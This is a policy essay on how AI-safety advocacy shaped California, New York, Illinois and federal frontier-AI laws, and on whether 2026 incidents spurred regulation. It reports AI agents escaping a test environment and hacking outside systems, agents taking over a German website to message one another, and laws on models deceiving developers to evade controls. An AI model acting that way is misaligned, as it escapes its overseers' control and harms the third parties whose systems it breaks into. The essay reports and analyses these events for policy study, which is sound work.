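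One concession had a lasting benefit for the advocates. The earlier bill would have required companies to send their safety plans to the new regulator. The amended bill dropped the regulator and required companies to publish the plans instead, with some redactions, according to the co-sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Publication later became the main requirement of every state law on frontier AI.

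The bill also had a technical flaw. It covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and the state could later change the operations threshold but not lower the cost threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. At the 2029 price, a model trained with three times that many operations would still be exempt.

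The Assembly passed the final version of SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Astral Codex Ten replied that neither side had wanted stricter rules for small models. It blamed the veto on Newsom's donors, above all Ron Conway, an investor who had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021.

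The blog relied on anonymous supporters of the bill and had no direct evidence that Conway changed the governor's mind. Newsom had other reasons to hesitate, since Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. He signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the same weeks, so he did not object to AI laws in general.

Public opinion probably did not cause the veto. Astral Codex Ten reports that 62% of Californians were in favour and 25% against in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on. Wiener remembers support of nearly 80%. Kevin Frazier, one of his interviewers, put little weight on such polls and compared them to asking people whether quasars will end the world.

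### From liability to transparency

Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier AI. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Wiener says that two of the three had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report still recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, had similarly proposed after the veto that it be split into smaller measures on transparency, whistleblowers and audits.

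Some of the advocates' proposals were therefore acceptable to people who had rejected the whole package. That makes it more likely that California would eventually have adopted them anyway. But Newsom convened the experts because he had just vetoed SB 1047, so without that bill they might not have written their report.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 with only CalCompute and whistleblower protection. In July he added disclosure and incident reporting. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, presented these additions as the experts' recommendations. It again co-sponsored the bill, with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The advocates had lost in 2024, but a report by the governor's own advisers now supported much of what they wanted. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

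Their main concession was liability. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. SB 1047 would have forbidden a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

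Late amendments weakened the bill further. San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that they cut fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and removed outside audits. A company must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, only if the theft leads to death or injury, when the warning may be too late. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, some of whose donors also fund AI safety groups, supported this reporting with a grant, but anyone can check the changes against the drafts.

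One clause that survived is hard to explain without the influence of worried researchers. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The rule applies even if nobody has been hurt. Campaigners against deepfakes or discrimination had no reason to ask for it. The clause is a much weaker version of the rules on deception that Barnett expected from the federal government, and it became law through a bill that AI safety groups sponsored.

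### New York copies California

Alex Bores, a New York assembly member with a master's degree in machine learning, is close to being a worried researcher. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he said that companies' failure to honor the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House motivated his bill, the RAISE Act. He had studied the objections to SB 1047, and his draft left out that bill's proposed board of regulators and its requirement that companies be able to shut a model down.

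MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the original bill included outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, but legislators removed both before passing it in June 2025. Bores's office thought New York's labour law already protected most of these whistleblowers. The bill they passed still prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

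Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's entire text with California's, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. New York governors can ask for such changes as a condition of signing a bill. Legislative leaders got some provisions restored, according to City & State (2025), and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The later amendment removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines by 90%. San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from California's law matched its text by about 95%.

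The matching wording shows that Hochul's text came from California's, which was a compromise between AI safety groups and companies. It does not show that the companies wrote the wording. If nobody had campaigned for SB 1047 and SB 53, Hochul would have had no such law to copy, and the companies would probably have asked her for a veto instead.

New York kept some stricter provisions. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, can write further rules and will charge large developers for its costs. If the history of the FDA is a guide, an office with its own staff and income may eventually matter more than the lost fines. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

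### Illinois brings back the audits

Illinois's SB 315 met far less resistance. The Senate approved it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Anthropic supported it, and so did OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047. Legislators were responding partly to industry lobbyists who wanted the states to create a "de facto" national standard, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances as Advocates Say It's Only the First Step* (Schweikert, 2026). These companies had the same motive as the large food manufacturers of 1906.

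But Illinois went beyond that standard and became the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, supported the requirement. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, complained that Illinois was departing from the framework three states were supposed to share. Legislators kept the audits but delayed them until 2028 and specified who could carry them out.

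SB 1047, an early version of SB 53 and the first draft of the RAISE Act had all included audits, and California's experts had also called for independent assessment. The proposal was therefore already available when Illinois legislators were willing to adopt it, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. But the audits check whether a company kept to its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with a weak framework could pass.

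The table compares the main provisions of the state bills and laws.

| Provision | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold, besides 10²⁶ operations | $100 million training cost | $500 million revenue | $100 million training cost | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
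| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 30% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million | $3 million |

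The requirements that survived everywhere concern what companies must disclose. Only SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have stopped a company from releasing a model, and neither took effect in that form.

### AI laws with other sponsors

States have passed many AI laws that worried researchers did not seek. The trade association BSA counted 191 state AI bills in 2023, 14 of which became law, and almost 700 in 2024, 113 of which became law. MultiState counted well over 1,000 bills and more than 100 new laws in 2025. The two organisations may define an AI bill differently, so the totals are a better guide to the trend than to the exact growth.

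None of the AI laws passed in 2023 or 2024 set safety rules for frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act did so in 2025, but they made up less than 2% of that year's AI laws. Frontier safety bills were probably also a small share of the AI bills introduced. California's legislature considered more than 50 AI bills in its 2024 session, and SB 1047 was the only prominent one about catastrophic risk.

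Texas and California restricted deceptive deepfake videos of election candidates in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. A federal law enacted in May 2025 requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, after a campaign by teenage victims, their families and Melania Trump.

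Laws to protect children have had similar support. Parents whose children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to legislators. In 2025, New York and California required companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express thoughts of self-harm. Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had sponsored.

Laws against discrimination have had more trouble. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing and loans, but legislators postponed it after companies and the governor objected. Job applicants rejected by software seldom know why, so discrimination has fewer recognisable victims than deepfakes or chatbots do.

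Like China's early rules, these laws support the default view on whether governments will regulate AI at all. But victims, parents, actors and civil rights groups campaigned for them, so they do not show that laws arrive without advocacy. None of those campaigns led to tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models. That could be because such tests need worried researchers to propose them, or because the disasters they are meant to prevent had no victims yet in 2025. The comparison does not show which explanation is right.

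### The fight over pre-emption

A federal rule overriding state law could undo all of these measures. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed a revised version of the provision in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove it once he knew he had lost.

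AI safety groups opposed the moratorium, as did forty state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, children's advocates, and musicians who wanted to keep Tennessee's law against AI imitations of their voices. These other opponents probably influenced more Republican senators than warnings about catastrophe did. If so, support for laws that worried researchers had no part in, such as Tennessee's, helped protect the laws those researchers were still trying to pass.

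An attempt to add pre-emption to a defence bill also failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept burdensome ones. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

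### Election money

Both sides then tried to influence who would write the federal rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light federal regulation, had $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which supports stricter rules, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

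Their most expensive contest was over Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. The result gave other legislators a reason to fear sponsoring an AI safety law, but it also led to protests by OpenAI employees, after which Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation.

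| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 elections | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 | 41 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate, 85% against 59%, is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of the winners it backed also disagree with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then supported state AI regulation. Public First helped elect Wiener to the House, along with Manny Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's law.

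The general election was a poor test of either network. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both largely stopped supporting candidates directly after the primaries. Democrats did well partly by campaigning against technology companies and data centres. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Voters who dislike data centres may support AI regulation without caring about losing control of AI, so the result helps worried researchers only if they can turn some of that anger into support for their own proposals.

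A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents of an AI law therefore have the same advantage that defenders of existing policy had in Baumgartner's study of lobbying.

### Did wealthy donors buy these laws?

Critics say a few rich people who believe in effective altruism (EA) paid for much of this influence. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded "EA just doing EA things" to a list of SB 1047's supporters, some of whom had funding from Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

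Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy funded a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, and that the foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

The money clearly gave worried researchers more staff and better access. If the donors' critics are right about how much the money achieved, their accounts are some of the best evidence for the advocacy view, because they had no wish to flatter the advocates. But opponents of a campaign often exaggerate its power, as Dür warned. RAND also had long-standing relations with the government, so officials might have asked for its advice whoever funded it.

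Supporters of the bills reply that their opponents were richer and had more to gain. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, gave up company shares worth about $20 million after critics called them a conflict of interest, according to Astral Codex Ten. Several of the bills' opponents had invested in AI companies. In New York, both sides also raised money for Hochul while she was deciding on the RAISE Act. Bores co-hosted one event that raised nearly $250,000, according to San Francisco Public Press.

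This reply has become weaker since Anthropic started funding so much of the campaign. The company sells AI models and could gain if regulation burdened its rivals more than itself. The state laws give it little advantage of this kind, because they apply equally to Anthropic and the other largest developers and exempt smaller ones from most duties. Its lobbying is still a reason not to credit independent researchers with every success of the safety groups.

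Some people who want more regulation make a different criticism. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute told Government Technology that defining critical harm only by catastrophes overlooks surveillance of workers, injuries from software that sets the pace of work, and the strain data centres put on power grids. The legislative record gives limited support to her claim of neglect. More than 98% of the state AI laws of 2025 dealt with something other than frontier safety, and Bores had also worked on bills against discrimination. But the count does not measure how strong those laws are or how much time journalists and officials spent on extinction instead, so some attention may still have been diverted.

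### Judging each measure

Groups worried about catastrophe have helped pass every American frontier safety law. That alone is weak evidence that their advocacy produced the laws, because they worked where legislators were already interested. The origin of SB 1047 is stronger evidence, because Wiener has described who persuaded him, and the later laws borrowed from his bill or its successor.

The researchers' effect on timing is the hardest to estimate. California had regulated data privacy and net neutrality when Congress would not, so it might have regulated frontier AI within a few years anyway. Without SB 1047, though, California would have had no vetoed bill to revise in 2025, and New York and Illinois would have had no model to copy.

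| Measure | Passage | Timing | Content | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Some order was likely anyway | Little effect; ChatGPT explains it better | Large effect on reporting and testing | Weak; Trump repealed it |
| SB 1047 | Advocates got it through the legislature, but not past the governor | Put the subject on the agenda early | Large effect, though companies weakened it | None as a law, but later laws reused parts of it |
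| SB 53 | Unlikely in 2025 without advocates | Probably earlier, by an uncertain margin | Disclosure and reporting of deception; no liability or audits | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Unlikely in 2025 without advocates | Probably earlier, with a year's delay before it applies | Mostly California's text, with faster reporting and a new office | Not yet in force |
| SB 315 | Easy once large companies supported it | Probably earlier, because two models existed | Annual audits, which safety groups had sought since 2024 | Not yet in force |

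Even where advocates had a large influence on the law, its immediate effect on companies may be modest. Wiener observed that the main AI companies had already promised to test their models and said they had safety policies. SB 53 mostly makes it harder for them to abandon those policies quietly, which matters little unless competition later gives a company a reason to break its promises.

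## Do incidents and growing capability bring stricter AI law without campaigning?

On the default view, governments will tighten AI law as the systems grow more capable and their harms become visible. Capability and visible harms both increased quickly in 2026, which makes the year a useful but imperfect test, because worried researchers campaigned throughout. The dates and wording of the year's proposals help to separate what officials did in response to events from what they took from advocates.

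### Will there be a fire alarm?

The best-known argument against expecting a timely response predates these events. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this mainly to fear of looking foolish, rather than doubt about the fire. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

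Yudkowsky predicted that AI would give many warning signs, but that people would never reach a point, before it was too late, when they could all act on the danger without fear of ridicule. He argued that whenever a machine did something impressive, experts could say the task had turned out to be easier than it looked, as they could when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was 50 years away.

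Schubert argued in reply to Hobbhahn that harm from a fast-improving technology would alarm people more than an oil spill does, which suggests the opposite. The two arguments are partly compatible, because Yudkowsky was writing about whether people would agree that human-level AI was near, and Schubert about how they would react to actual harm. Voters could demand rules after an accident while experts were still arguing about when human-level AI would arrive.

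By late 2026 Yudkowsky's prediction looked partly wrong, because people could now express alarm about AI without embarrassment. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking for help to slow AI development if necessary. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia called the situation a "four-alarm fire". But people still disagreed about whether the danger was real. In September President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

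One reader of the 2017 essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. If AI incidents work the same way, an incident will have more effect on officials who already know what it might mean. This fits Birkland's finding that a disaster has the most effect where an organised community is ready to interpret it.

### The incidents of 2026

The year's political change began with an advance in AI capability, before any widely known accident. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterwards, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

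The best-known incident followed in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during security tests that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left connected to the internet.

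In another case, OpenAI agents took over a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another. The public learned of it only in September, when Reuters reported that company officials had known for weeks (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

People also used AI agents to commit crimes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This explanation blames the victims' weak defences more than the makers of the models, much as earlier safety campaigns blamed crashes on drivers instead of car design.

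Unlike the *Moselle* explosion, these events had few witnesses, and the public learned of them only from companies and journalists.

### What the White House did

The executive branch reacted within weeks. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The same month, his administration used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from the public. It also asked OpenAI for a limited release of the GPT-5.6 models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

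This is the best evidence for the default view in the American record. The administration had tried to override state safety laws, yet it restricted frontier models because of what they could do, and no advocate had won it over with a campaign on extinction. But the review was voluntary, and the Commerce Department lifted the export controls by the end of the month. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with Trump that also relied mainly on voluntary measures. A White House task force has since set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

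The National Security Agency (NSA) seems to have acted in the same way. *The New York Times* reported in early December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' models had found weaknesses in the methods that protect data, and the companies had told the government. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced no pause but said that they had restricted access to the findings. Protecting codes is part of the NSA's job, so the companies' disclosure was enough to prompt the request without a campaign. The request was not a law, however, and the companies were apparently free to decline it.

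Growing capability had not always had this effect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a political shift after 2023, the year governments gathered for the first AI safety summit. International meetings moved on to investment and adoption, and the federal government began to oppose state rules on frontier AI. Models improved throughout that period, which suggests that growing capability alone is not enough to tighten policy.

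### Where the federal bills came from

Congress has produced many AI bills but has enacted none of them. The FRONTIER Act is the easiest to trace. It came from a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June, six weeks before Hugging Face reported the breach. The draft already required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, so the breach can't explain the bill's main requirements. The requirements closely resemble those in state laws that AI safety groups had supported, and Trahan's office said the draft would bring the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

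The sponsors gave several reasons for the bill when they introduced it on 23 July (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Trahan and Obernolte cited AI's growing capability. Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, cited the system that had broken out of its test environment. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the draft. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, says it developed and championed the bill's central idea, a market of licensed organisations that check whether companies have reduced catastrophic risks. Fathom has an interest in claiming credit, but Peters had less reason to credit people outside Congress.

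The AI Kill Switch Act had a simpler origin. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI's admission. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The 1962 drug law was similarly mismatched to the thalidomide disaster that got it through Congress.

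The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would direct a federal centre to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, has the clearest link to worried researchers. The Office of Rep. Whitesides states that the bill "responds directly" to the July statement by AI company employees. This acknowledgement is close to what Collier calls a smoking gun, because sponsors seldom name the advocates who prompted them.

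In the autumn, legislators proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, although the original FRONTIER Act would have.

| | FRONTIER, as revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
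| Main control | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards, and power to block release |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |
| Formal Republican support | None | None | One representative |

Hashim and colleagues think Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would write into law what the Trump administration already does. If so, part of its content comes from the government's own response to capability. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who released an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). It would let the federal centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and so in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No incident in 2026 would have suggested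 such a limit by itself. Four months before the outline, the employees had asked in their statement for the means to pace AI development, but this shared aim is weaker evidence of their influence than an acknowledgement like Whitesides's.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance or that can dominate humans. Sanders openly relies on expert opinion, telling the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say we cannot control the technology, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

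The incidents gave sponsors a reason to act that week and an example to cite. Most of the demanding provisions came from people who had been thinking about the problem for longer, as the boiler plate provisions did in 1852. The safety review that Congress added after the Elixir deaths is an exception, but AI has had no comparable disaster.

### Is Congress slow?

By 5 December, 137 days had passed since OpenAI's admission. Congress took 73 days to pass a law after the *Moselle* explosion and about 11 months after thalidomide's withdrawal in Germany, so it's too early to count the lack of an AI statute against the default view. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* observes that Obernolte and Trahan closed gaps in their draft, tightened its deadlines and turned it into a bill in only seven weeks, which is quick for Congress on any subject.

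Saxena reports that bills from Obernolte and Trahan's wider package had cleared a House committee by the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Congress was away for much of August and September and left again to campaign for the midterm elections. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

### Why popular reforms stall

Most Americans want AI regulated. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

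The exit poll is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because its question combined AI and data centres. People also rated how much that one subject mattered rather than ranking it against inflation or health care, and almost any prominent subject rates highly when the pollster names it.

Even strong support may not be enough. In April 2026 Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), which calls for an international ban on further increases in AI capability. A reply with a similar title, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* (Kuperman, 2026), objects that no such law will pass until politicians fear losing their seats over it. Kuperman gives three examples of reforms that stalled:

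- Majorities of Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law.
- More Americans have favoured than opposed ending the embargo on Cuba since 1999, but it is still in force.
- Asbestos has long been known to cause cancer, but the Environmental Protection Agency did not ban its main remaining form until 2024.

Kuperman chose these examples because they had stalled, so they show that popularity is not sufficient but can't be used to estimate how often popular reforms fail. Asbestos fits least well, because Kuperman concedes that there is little polling on it, and the EPA had tried to ban most uses in 1989 before a court overturned the rule. Marijuana may be the closest parallel, since many states legalised it while Congress did nothing, and states have also led on frontier AI.

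The party split in the new Congress is a more direct obstacle. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

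Legislators who all favour "regulation" still disagree over licensing, liability and whether federal rules should override state law. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. An opponent of one bill can therefore prefer another without having to defend unregulated AI.

### Companies that ask for limits

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace of development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. They had not done so in the food and chemicals cases, where the large food manufacturers of 1906 and DuPont in 1988 asked for rules they expected to survive better than their rivals would.

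But Amodei and Hassabis also count as worried researchers. Their motives may be mixed, and nobody can observe motives directly, so it is more useful to compare what a company asks for with the alternatives already before Congress.

Anthropic's record on this test is uneven. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft resembles the weak bills that drug companies' lawyers wrote in the 1930s.

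On 30 November Amodei published a much stricter outline. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would let the government block unsafe models, place independent evaluators inside companies and perhaps require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still rejected a pause, and critics argued that his plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

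The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in a paper that such proposals could lead to regulatory capture and create "regulatory moats" that keep out smaller competitors. It also says that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risk and may neglect civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

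A company risks little by outlining strict rules in an essay until its lobbyists support the same terms in Congress. Until then, these calls are weaker evidence that companies will accept a demanding law than that a law has become harder to oppose openly. Employees who speak out take a greater personal risk. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three such employees in October, one of whom believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

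### How AI differs from earlier hazards

Steamboat boilers in 1852 worked much as they had in 1838, so a law that came 14 years late could still address the right danger. AI changes faster than legislators can write rules for it. OpenAI, for example, began releasing its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 and launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would apply from July 2028, to models that nobody has yet built. The act partly allows for this by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt development almost immediately.

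Earlier safety laws, such as the steamboat acts, also improved through repeated failure. Yudkowsky argues that people might not get a second attempt with a superhuman AI, because it could hide its intentions until they were unable to stop it. If he is right, the worst harm can't be the focusing event for the law that would have prevented it. The incidents of 2026 give some support to a more hopeful view, since the agents caused limited damage and people discovered what they had done. But because these are only the failures that people noticed, they are little evidence of whether a more capable system would hide its actions.

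Another difference is that many of the people best placed to warn about AI work for the companies that stricter laws would regulate. The biologists at Asilomar mostly depended on public grants, and the crash researchers did not work for General Motors. AI company employees learn of dangers early but risk their jobs by speaking out, and their employers can keep incidents secret for weeks, as OpenAI did with the German website. The AI industry controls information much as the Ethyl Corporation did, but a large difference is that some AI company heads say publicly that their own product might cause a catastrophe.

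Rivalry between states weakens the case for any national law. A country that required safer mines protected its own miners whatever its neighbours did. Yudkowsky points out that a dangerous AI could come just as easily from a data centre abroad, so he wants a treaty that puts advanced chips under international supervision. Trump regards AI as critical to global competition, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which posed the same problem, but only after several had built them.

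### Can warnings make things worse?

Some people who share the researchers' fears think early warnings can backfire. One danger is that if experts predict catastrophe and years pass without one, politicians who supported them will look foolish and may not listen when the risk is greatest. This seemed more plausible in 2023 than it does now. Agents have since broken out of tests, which falls short of a catastrophe but makes the old warnings look less like false alarms.

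Warnings can also provoke opposition. In spring 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because a small technical community sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action. The article criticizes this order more than the decision to warn people at all. Yudkowsky condemned the violence and argued that it could not work, since other people would continue the research.

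Advocates could instead talk only about familiar harms such as fraud. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for speaking openly about extinction. It quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. He doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but still favours prudent steps against the worst case. A few endorsements chosen by a book's supporters can't show how most officials react. However, the employees' statement did lead to a bill within months, and a campaign limited to fraud would probably have led to a bill on that subject instead.

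The response to a warning may itself do harm. *Democratising Risk* calls this "response risk" and argues that studying existential risk could lead to recommendations that leave humanity worse off. Yudkowsky's proposed treaty is an obvious candidate, because its members would destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed, even in a country with nuclear arms. He replies that stating the threat clearly in advance makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out. That may be true, but it depends on every government believing the threat, and the treaty is much riskier than any provision of the bills before Congress.

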